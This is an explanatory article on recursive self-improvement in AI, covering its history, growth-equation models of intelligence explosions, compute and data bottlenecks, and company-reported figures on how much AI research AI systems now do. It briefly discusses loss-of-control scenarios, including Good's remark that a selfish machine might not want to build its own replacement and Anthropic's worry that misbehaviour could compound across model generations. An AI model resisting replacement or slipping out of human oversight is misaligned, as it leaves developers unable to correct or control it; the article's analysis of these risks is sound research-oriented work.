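# Recursive self-improvement of AI systems: what it means, why it is considered a risk, and how it could shift power inside AI companies

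## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn contribute more to building the next ones. For example, a model that writes good training code helps produce a model that writes better training code. In the full form of the process, called the closed loop, an AI system designs and builds its successor without people. With or without human involvement, the process might make AI capabilities grow at an accelerating rate. Such a period is usually called an intelligence explosion.

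No company has publicly shown a closed loop. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, but that AI systems already do significant parts of AI research. So the interesting cases lie in between, and placing them requires knowing what AI research consists of.

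### How a company builds a frontier model

A model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude is a large neural network. Engineers write a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until it does better on a huge body of data, rather than writing its abilities line by line, and they find out afterwards what it can do. Building a better model therefore mostly means finding a better way to train it, which researchers do by trying different ones.

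OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use AI, divides this work into six phases taken from the research institute Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. A team starts by choosing a direction and deciding how much computing capacity to give it. It then designs experiments to test, with little computing, whether a change to the network's structure or the mix of data, for example, would help. It writes the code, assembles the datasets, launches the training runs and watches them for crashes, bugs and unsafe behaviour. Then it interprets the results, which is difficult because a gain may be noise or may vanish at a larger scale. The ideas that hold up go into the main training run, and the company tests the resulting model for abilities and dangers. Finally, its leaders decide whether to release the model or keep it as an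 internal model, one that the company uses but has not released.

Until about 2023, people did all of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how that changed at Anthropic, one of the few frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general models. From 2023, its staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted them into their own files. From 2025, they used coding agents, systems in which a model edits whole files itself. Now the agents also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents, and Anthropic's model, Claude, writes most of the code the company adopts. Anthropic says Claude can also match or outperform skilled people at carrying out an experiment someone else has specified.

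Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's research judgment, the ability to choose which problems, experiments and results matter. It compares levels of judgment to seniority among its own employees: a newcomer gets a broken button to fix, a more experienced engineer gets a vague problem such as a slow network, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can handle much more senior work than it once could, but it still falls short in research judgment. OpenAI describes a similar division of work. Its people still choose what to work on, pick the ideas and findings worth following up, and have the final word on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system, while high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of what its agents write. Both companies are describing themselves and sell the agents in question, but Sarma and colleagues, who have no model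 to sell, agree with them on this point.

### The inputs to progress

Better models come from four inputs. Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train models, run them and test research ideas. Data is what the models learn from. Algorithms are the training methods and network designs that determine how capable a model becomes with a given amount of compute and data. Research labour is the work of finding better algorithms and preparing better data.

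In AI research automation, AI systems take over the work of developing models from people. This directly replaces only human labour, and it affects algorithms and data indirectly, by changing who does the research. It has little effect on compute in the short run, because chips and power plants take money and time to build. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

How far extra labour can speed up AI progress is an open question. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, discusses it in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. Adding compute alone brings steeply diminishing returns. By a rule of thumb he cites, going from 90 to 99 per cent reliability takes ten times the compute, and reaching 99.9 per cent takes another tenfold increase. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, and Ball reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's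 chief executive, that a single company's efficiency gains amount to roughly a factor of four each year. Those gains come mostly from many small improvements, such as adjustments to the network, cleaner datasets and better tooling. Finding them is largely software engineering, which is why Ball thinks AI systems can take over so much of the work. But he does not know how many such gains remain. His scenarios range from a tenfold increase in the yearly improvement to an increase of only a fifth, and in the most pessimistic case the automated researchers only find sooner what people would have found anyway.

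### Three things with one name

People use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three arrangements. In AI assistance, researchers do the research and use AI tools to do it faster. In people-directed automation, AI systems do most of the work while people choose the direction and judge the results. The closed loop removes people from the design and building altogether. A simplified division of labour looks like this:

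| Step | AI assistance | People-directed automation | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a direction | People | People | AI systems |
| Designing experiments | People | Mostly AI systems | AI systems |
| Writing code, running training | People with AI tools | AI systems | AI systems |
| Interpreting results | People | AI systems, with people judging what to trust | AI systems |
| Testing the model | People with AI tools | AI systems, with people checking | AI systems, perhaps with people checking |
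| Deciding on release | People | People | Possibly still people |

In the bottom row, a company could let AI systems design and build each successor and still have its leaders decide whether to release it. Those leaders would then be judging a model that none of their staff had built.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a path on which AI first helps with programming, then becomes more autonomous, and eventually makes discoveries itself. Predictions diverged about what happens after AI systems become autonomous developers, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

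The public debate is less orderly because people define the term differently. Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press report in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that some leading companies count any use of AI feedback to improve models, while others count only AI that pursues the improvement fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told them that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, was referring to the autonomous version when he called pursuing it probably the worst idea in human history. Elon Musk said in March that each of xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", but added that the process was not yet fully automated.

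By Thickstun's definition, recursive self-improvement has therefore begun, and had begun well before 2026. By Anthropic's definition, which requires a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, it has not begun, as Anthropic itself says. OpenAI avoids the yes-or-no question by describing milestones toward "full RSI". It says it has reached one of them, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

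In *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball, writing for himself and not for OpenAI, proposes distinguishing weak from strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology plays a key part in making more and better versions of itself, as iron tools did in ironworking and railways did in laying more track. It is strong when the technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models improving faster on "well-specified tasks", but Ball suspects that it was mostly people who specified those tasks.

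That is a fair question, but his category of weak recursion covers both a researcher with a good code editor and a company where agents do 95% of the work, which are very different situations for the people employed there. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, makes a common objection. He calls the idea of AI generating ever better AI by itself nonsense, because a system would also have to enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Those are serious obstacles to a closed loop, but not to automation directed by people, who can supply whatever the system lacks.

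### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than any machine that could have tested it. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, told an IBM audience in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper of 1965 (some citations give 1966). The argument has four steps:

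1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

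Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out this condition, but the writer Vernor Vinge kept it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about that, but the four steps don't depend on the date.

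The doubtful word is "unquestionably". Step 3 gives a better machine, but an explosion needs the improvements to keep coming at a sufficient rate, and each could be smaller or harder to find than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis: an increase in a system's intelligence yields a proportional increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had earlier written of a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself, took up the problem. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated it as a question about returns on investment: how much further improvement does a system get by spending its improved abilities on improving itself? Low returns give what he called a fizzle, high ones an explosion. (The growth equation behind this belongs to the next section.)

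The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wider audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a review, Brundage (2015) judged the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier literature.

### From a program to an organisation

In Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion scenario, a single AI improves quickly by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing more hardware. Today the discussion is mostly about a company whose researchers are AI systems. The economist Robin Hanson came close to this idea in his 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky, when he considered an imaginary firm called UberTool whose tools make its own tool developers more productive.

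Good's step 1 requires a machine that surpasses people at everything. In the newer picture, a company's loop can start with systems that are merely good at AI research, or at parts of it, and can strengthen gradually. This loop is also slower and more exposed to bottlenecks, because a neural network cannot simply edit itself into a better one. People or AI systems have to run experiments and train a new model, which takes compute.

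The system that makes the improvements and the improved system are different models. Good (1962) remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. In a company, however, AI systems that do research build their own replacements, so what they build into those replacements is a question of alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what its developers intend.

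An organisation that improves itself starts with employees, managers and a budget, unlike the older picture of a program alone with its source code. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that as long as compute is scarce, someone must divide it among rival research directions, and that companies do this through bureaucracy and office politics, which he thinks are much harder to automate than coding. How many employees the company continues to need depends on how far self-improvement goes.

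### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic's June 2026 essay describes three possibilities. The first is a stall. Growth that looks exponential may flatten, because more compute and data may not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Limits on chip production or electricity could also hold back growth, as could an outside shock to the supply of either. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a curve that will flatten looks the same as one that won't until shortly before it bends.

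In the second future, AI development becomes substantially automated while people still choose directions and judge results. Anthropic believes this is where things are likely heading, and imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. It gives no derivation for those numbers, and it cites Amdahl's law as a reason for caution. Under this rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people keep a twentieth of the original work and do it no faster than before, the whole process can go at most twenty times as fast. This is already happening at Anthropic, where Claude produces code faster than people can review it and human review has become a bottleneck.

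The company also argues that gains would compound even if Claude never acquired good research judgment, because most progress is incremental and Claude does incremental work well. The premise is plausible, but gains would compound only if each new model also raised researchers' output further than the last one did. A single lasting boost would make progress faster, but progress would not keep accelerating.

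The third future is the closed loop. The pace of progress would depend on compute or on how quickly AI systems find more efficient methods, and people would move to oversight and verification. Anthropic is least certain about alignment in this future. The models might solve problems that people have not, or the rare misbehaviour of today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control of them.

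Staff have reason to care about the second future, although the danger of the third gets most of the attention. In the second, people still choose directions, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the total work and describes as the job of its most senior employees. In Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines a company with 1,000 technical staff, 800 of them searching for gains within current methods and 200 exploring new ones. He expects agents to let the 800 do far more. The company might well keep all of them, but it could also get the same output as before from far fewer people.

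Colleagues at AI companies already rely on one another less in some ways. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours for researchers with failing experiments after attendance at several such sessions declined. An Anthropic employee said that people now ask Claude for the small favours they used to ask of one another, each of which left "a little debt". The few people who set directions may become harder to replace than ever. For everyone else, automation directed by people is enough to change how much the company loses if they refuse to do the work, even without AI that can build its own successor.

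## When would the feedback loop speed itself up?

The loop speeds itself up, rather than giving progress a single boost, only if research effort grows fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Most work on intelligence explosions models this by adapting an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research by people.

### The growth equation

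In the version for AI, the equation is:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^k

- A is software efficiency, or how much a company gets out of a given amount of compute. When A doubles, the same result takes half the compute.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers at work.
- k measures how well extra effort pays off when everyone works at once. At k = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
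- b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At b = 0, a constant effort would raise A by the same percentage every year. At b = 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage keeps shrinking.

With human researchers, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, R doubles whenever A doubles, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with A (and ignoring a constant that only sets the units) turns the right-hand side into A^(1−b) × A^k, or A^(1+k−b). Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(k−b).

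If k is larger than b, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If k and b are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if k is smaller, progress slows down. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = k/b, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. The ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

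Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, derive the same condition in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They identify the weakest step as the assumption that R grows in proportion to A. This holds if A measures how cheaply a model runs, because a company can run more copies of a cheaper model. But the existing estimates for AI measure how cheaply a company can train a model, and better training gives it a more capable researcher rather than more researchers. The usual assumption therefore understates the feedback if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, and overstates it if extra capability adds little.

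### A worked example

Suppose b = 1 and the first doubling of A takes 4 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(k−1), so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last if k = 1.2, and 1.15 times as long if k = 0.8.

| Months needed | k = 1.2 | k = 1 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second doubling | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Fifth doubling | 2.3 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
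| Tenth doubling | 1.1 | 4.0 | 13.9 |
| All ten together | 23 | 40 | 81 |

Small differences in k matter a great deal by the tenth doubling, when efficiency has risen about a thousandfold. The lengths depend only on the difference between k and b, so the column for k = 1.2 with b = 1 also applies to k = 1 with b = 0.8. The second pair is consistent with economists' usual assumption that k cannot exceed 1.

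In the k = 1.2 column, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so even an endless series of doublings would take only 4/(1 − 0.87), or about 31 months. Software efficiency would then be infinite according to the equation, but this isn't evidence that infinite progress is possible, because the equation leaves out limits that must take effect sooner. For example, the fiftieth doubling would have to take about three hours, which is too little time for any company to design, train and test a better model.

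In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Oxford researcher Toby Ord identifies the likely missing piece as the time needed to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of turns fit into any finite period, so A stays finite however much each turn adds, though it can still grow faster than exponentially. A could reach infinity at a definite date only if generation times shrank toward zero so fast that infinitely many turns fit into a finite period. Ord thinks this very unlikely. He expects the pace to climb from human speed to some much higher machine speed, hold there for a while, and then flatten as improvements run out.

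Even if r is below 1, automation would bring a one-off jump in R. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from OpenAI's compute alone, which is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens per task on research tasks that take a person up to a working day, so that compute could do the work of about 20 million researchers, whereas frontier AI companies employ thousands. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's.

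Going from thousands to millions is a thousandfold increase in R. At k = 0.8, the equation would turn that into a 250-fold increase in pace before the slowdown began. That is hard to believe, and it results from the equation having no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for Epoch AI, gives a more extreme example. With infinitely many brilliant researchers, the equation gives infinite progress in five minutes, although someone would still have to wait for the experiments to finish.

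### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet observed a company whose research is done entirely by AI systems, so every estimate of r comes from a period when people did the work. Ho and Whitfill compare research effort, measured by the number of published papers, with the growth of software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. For language models the 90% interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.2. The other two intervals reach down to 0.7 and 0.4, values at which the loop would slow down.

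Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would speed up at these central values. Averaged over the three fields, k is 1.40 and b is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

A k of 1.40 is odd, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never got in one another's way. Counting papers may miss much of the research effort. Keeping r the same but capping k at 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23, which is still fast but shows that the speed depends on k as well as r.

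Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came to language models from computer vision. For output, they had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume steady progress. They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025, which gives an r of about 0.96.

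Ho and Whitfill's most damaging calculation accounts for compute, which the worked example above ignored by assuming that research effort grows in step with the number of AI researchers. They guess that compute makes up about two thirds of a company's research spending. If that share also reflects how much compute contributes to research, and compute stays fixed while AI labour grows, the effective r is only a third of the estimate. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then falls to 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for the loop to speed itself up in any of the three fields.

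Other published work uses some of the same evidence. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that software progress could plausibly cause an explosion even if hardware stood still. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, build on this with a simulation whose inputs include r, the initial jump in pace and the distance to the limits of software. They guess that an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

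Davidson and Houlden say that both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. The papers therefore shouldn't count as two independent findings. Also in 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho surveyed the methods for making such estimates. Whitfill and Wu report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the survey's authors found it possible, based on imperfect evidence that varies by field, that returns are high enough for the feedback loop to speed itself up.

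r could be above 1, and several data sets give a central estimate above 1, but none of them is conclusive. Rapidly growing compute contributed to the progress in all of them, and Chan and colleagues note that this probably makes the estimates too high for a future in which compute stops growing. Most of the estimates also leave out gains made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low.

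### Chollet's objection

Some critics reject the whole approach, most famously the AI researcher François Chollet in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a mind cannot make itself more intelligent just by redesigning its own workings. He also argued that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. Science, for example, produces better tools for doing more science, and the number of scientists has grown enormously, yet progress looks roughly linear because each field gets harder as it advances.

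Yudkowsky replied that there is no historical example of the relevant kind, because the human brain stayed the same while science advanced. Scientists got better tools, but science did not produce millions of better scientists.

The growth equation suggests another answer. Chollet's example shows that b is above zero, meaning that ideas get harder to find. Believers in an intelligence explosion already accept that. Economists have found the same pattern in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research. An explosion depends on whether k exceeds b once research effort grows with A. We can't learn that directly from the progress of a human workforce that could not grow this way.

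Whether progress counts as linear also depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

These replies only partly answer the objection, because an AI system in a data centre still needs things from outside, such as experiments, data and time. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes a milder version of this argument in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He expects AI to become reliable at many tasks that now rarely work, while the people and companies using it still face largely the same constraints. The remaining dispute is about how tight those constraints are.

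### Steps that still need people

The simplest constraint is work that AI systems cannot do. By Amdahl's law, if they do 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at the old pace, the whole project goes at most 10 times as fast. If AI systems do their share 10 times as fast rather than instantly, the project goes about 5 times as fast. In AI research, the remaining 10% might be research judgment, or checking whether a result is real.

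But if people's share falls from 10% to 1%, the ceiling rises to 100. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that every 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. If that share shrinks fast enough, a company in the model can get past the bottleneck. The model deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it covers only AI labour replacing human labour.

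Nobody has good data on which tasks will be automated last. Even a tenfold limit on the speedup is not very reassuring, since a year of progress would then take about five weeks.

### Experiments

The need for compute to run experiments may be harder to get around. An AI researcher with a promising idea still has to test it on chips, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. σ is above 1 if careful thinking can largely replace experiments, and close to 0 if every idea needs its own large experiment.

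A standard formula makes this concrete. Let E be compute for experiments and L research labour, both set to 1 at the start and given equal weight:

R = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so if E stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the term with L shrinks to nothing and R approaches 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Unlimited labour can therefore multiply research effort by at most 2 at σ = 0.5 and by at most 16 at σ = 0.8. When σ is 1 or above, there is no ceiling. Giving compute a weight of two thirds instead of a half lowers the two ceilings to 1.5 and about 5.

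Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, takes ρ = −0.2, which corresponds to σ of about 0.83, and gets a ceiling of roughly 30. So a change in σ from 0.80 to 0.83 doubles the ceiling. Saying anything useful about how far an explosion could go would require knowing σ very precisely.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can substitute for each other. They used data on how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. If companies shift strongly toward compute when it gets cheaper relative to wages, the two must be good substitutes. Their first estimate, 2.58, suggested that they are. When they counted experiments as large as the companies' best models instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. Compute had become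 far cheaper relative to wages, but the models had grown so much that experiments of that size had become more expensive. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

The same data thus support both "no ceiling" and "no gain at all". There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to fill many gaps. To estimate research compute, they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI later estimated that only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went into final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with that ratio. Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimate based on frontier-size experiments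 could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

Eth and Davidson respond to the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more experiments over time. But better algorithms also let developers train a better frontier model on the same chips. If an experiment has to resemble the frontier model to be useful, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

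Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI systems might get better at it. But some of the most important advances hardly show up in small experiments. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains with a lot of training compute than with a little. If most future advances are like that, progress on fixed compute would eventually stall, even with excellent algorithms.

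### Training time, data and physical limits

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. In the k = 1.2 example above, the doubling time falls below three months at the fourth doubling, less than a year in. If every doubling needed a new training run of that length, acceleration would stop there and progress would continue at a steady but still rapid pace. Companies could partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model with shorter rounds of additional training, using more efficient methods to reach a given level in less time, or getting larger gains from each run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these approaches could help.

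Data constrains some fields more than others. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's rate of progress. But in mathematics and programming, models now learn largely from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research partly works this way, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, by contrast, feedback comes from slow and costly laboratory work.

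AI systems might therefore become much better at AI research without becoming much better at most other things. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the first kind of ability narrow and the second broad, and think narrow ability is more likely to accelerate in the near term. They also expect "growth spurts", because the gains run into limits. Suppose training a model consists of two necessary processes that cost the same, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they make that process free, the total cost only halves. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves half its theoretical efficiency, research can at most double it.

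*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's agents to robots that help pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. Such agents can produce a burst of easy improvements, followed by a slowdown unless later models can make the harder ones. During the burst, a company would have trouble telling it apart from the start of an intelligence explosion.

Physical limits will eventually end any explosion, since there is some best possible algorithm for a given chip and some best possible chip. At that point r must fall below 1. Nobody knows how far away those limits are. Ord adds that improvement could stop well short of them, because a particular way of building AI may have a lower ceiling than AI in general, and because a system may stay weak in areas it could learn if it had the data.

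### Loops through chips

The analysis so far holds the stock of chips fixed. That is reasonable over a period of months, but AI systems can also help improve the chips. Three feedback loops are involved, and they run at very different speeds.

In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, training methods and data, and the company can use the results on chips it already owns. One cycle takes from seconds to months, with changes to the tools around a model at the fast end and a new main training run at the slow end.

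In the chip design loop, AI systems design better chips that existing factories can make. AI already helps with this. Design might take far less time than it does now, but a factory still has to make the chips and someone has to install them.

The chip production loop, in which AI systems help build more factories or develop better manufacturing processes, is the slowest. Ord estimates that replacing EUV lithography, the process that prints the finest features on today's chips, would take decades. Robots might speed up construction, but factories would have to make the robots too.

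A 1985 thought experiment by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff shows how powerful the hardware loops could be if these delays shrank. He imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the AI systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Like the 31 months above, this result shows where a model stops being realistic. Chip progress has required ever more labour and capital, and a new factory process needs some minimum time however fast its designers think.

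The loops can also reinforce one another, including through money. Better models earn revenue, which buys chips, which help train better models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this already happens inside AI companies. In their model, the loops' contributions add up, so a software loop too weak to sustain itself might become self-sustaining when combined with growing investment, though progress would accelerate more slowly. A compute bottleneck in the software loop could therefore delay an explosion by years without preventing it.

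### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The discussion so far concerns what would happen if AI systems did the research by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues, all economists, ask whether today's partial automation is already enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities grow faster and faster even if the number of human researchers, the amount of compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

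The answer depends on three quantities multiplied together:

1. how much software efficiency rises when research effort rises, which is r again;
2. how much AI capabilities rise when software efficiency rises;
3. how much research effort rises when AI capabilities rise.

If the product is above 1, the loop keeps accelerating on its own. The estimate for r is 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. Capabilities are measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds an estimated 4.5 points or so to that score. For the product to reach 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point.

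They have almost no direct evidence on the actual figure, so they make a rough calculation. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well short of 15%. The economists conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

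The true figure is probably even lower, because staff tend to overestimate their own productivity and engineering labour is only one part of research effort. If the gain were twofold, for instance, the figure would be about 4% per point.

The 15% threshold depends on uncertain estimates, however. It is based on software efficiency tripling each year, a 2024 estimate that covers only the initial training of models. The paper also lists a newer estimate of tenfold for the whole process. If only that figure changed, r would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, which is below the 9%. But if research effort is growing faster than the paper assumes, r is lower and the threshold is higher. It may be, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

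Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call its calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues, who cite the paper, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The calculation averages over more than a year in which AI systems went from editing code to running experiments, so the most recent models may well add more per point than the average. To find out, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research budgets among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much companies spend on those AI systems.

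## How much of AI research do AI systems do now?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and did none of it entirely alone. OpenAI reports that in October its agents completed, without help, nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Both figures are self-reported, like most of the public evidence. In January, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described that evidence as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

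*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks, the standard tests that outsiders can run, may not reflect how much research companies have really automated. METR spent 11 weeks going through Anthropic's internal data, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, but mainly to find out how much faster progress had become. The companies' own numbers are therefore the starting point for working out how research is divided between people and AI systems.

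### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published what it calls its R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI with six levels, from AL0 to AL5. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explain the upper levels, which look like this with Anthropic's results added:

| Level | Who does what | Share of the work, August 2026 |
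|---|---|---|
| AL5 | An AI system finds a problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys the solution | None |
| AL4, "leads" | An AI system does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | An AI system does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | AI plays a smaller part, or none | Less than 10% |

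Even when Claude "leads," a person sets the task and supervises the work, and Claude does not necessarily decide where the research should go. In February, the share at this level was under 1%.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic measured AI's contribution by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI contribution.

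Anthropic thus used its own models to rate how much of the work its models do. Using a second model as the judge guards against careless mistakes by the first, but the two probably miss many of the same errors. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees, which may make an outside check possible.

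The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may also exaggerate the underlying change. Work counts toward the 26% only once AI moves from "collaborates" to "leads". If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest gain in reliability would have moved them all above it at about the same time. Another such jump could follow, because most of the remaining work is now one level below "leads".

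### Writing code

AI systems have taken over coding more visibly than any other part of AI research. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code and the remainder includes files generated by other software. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

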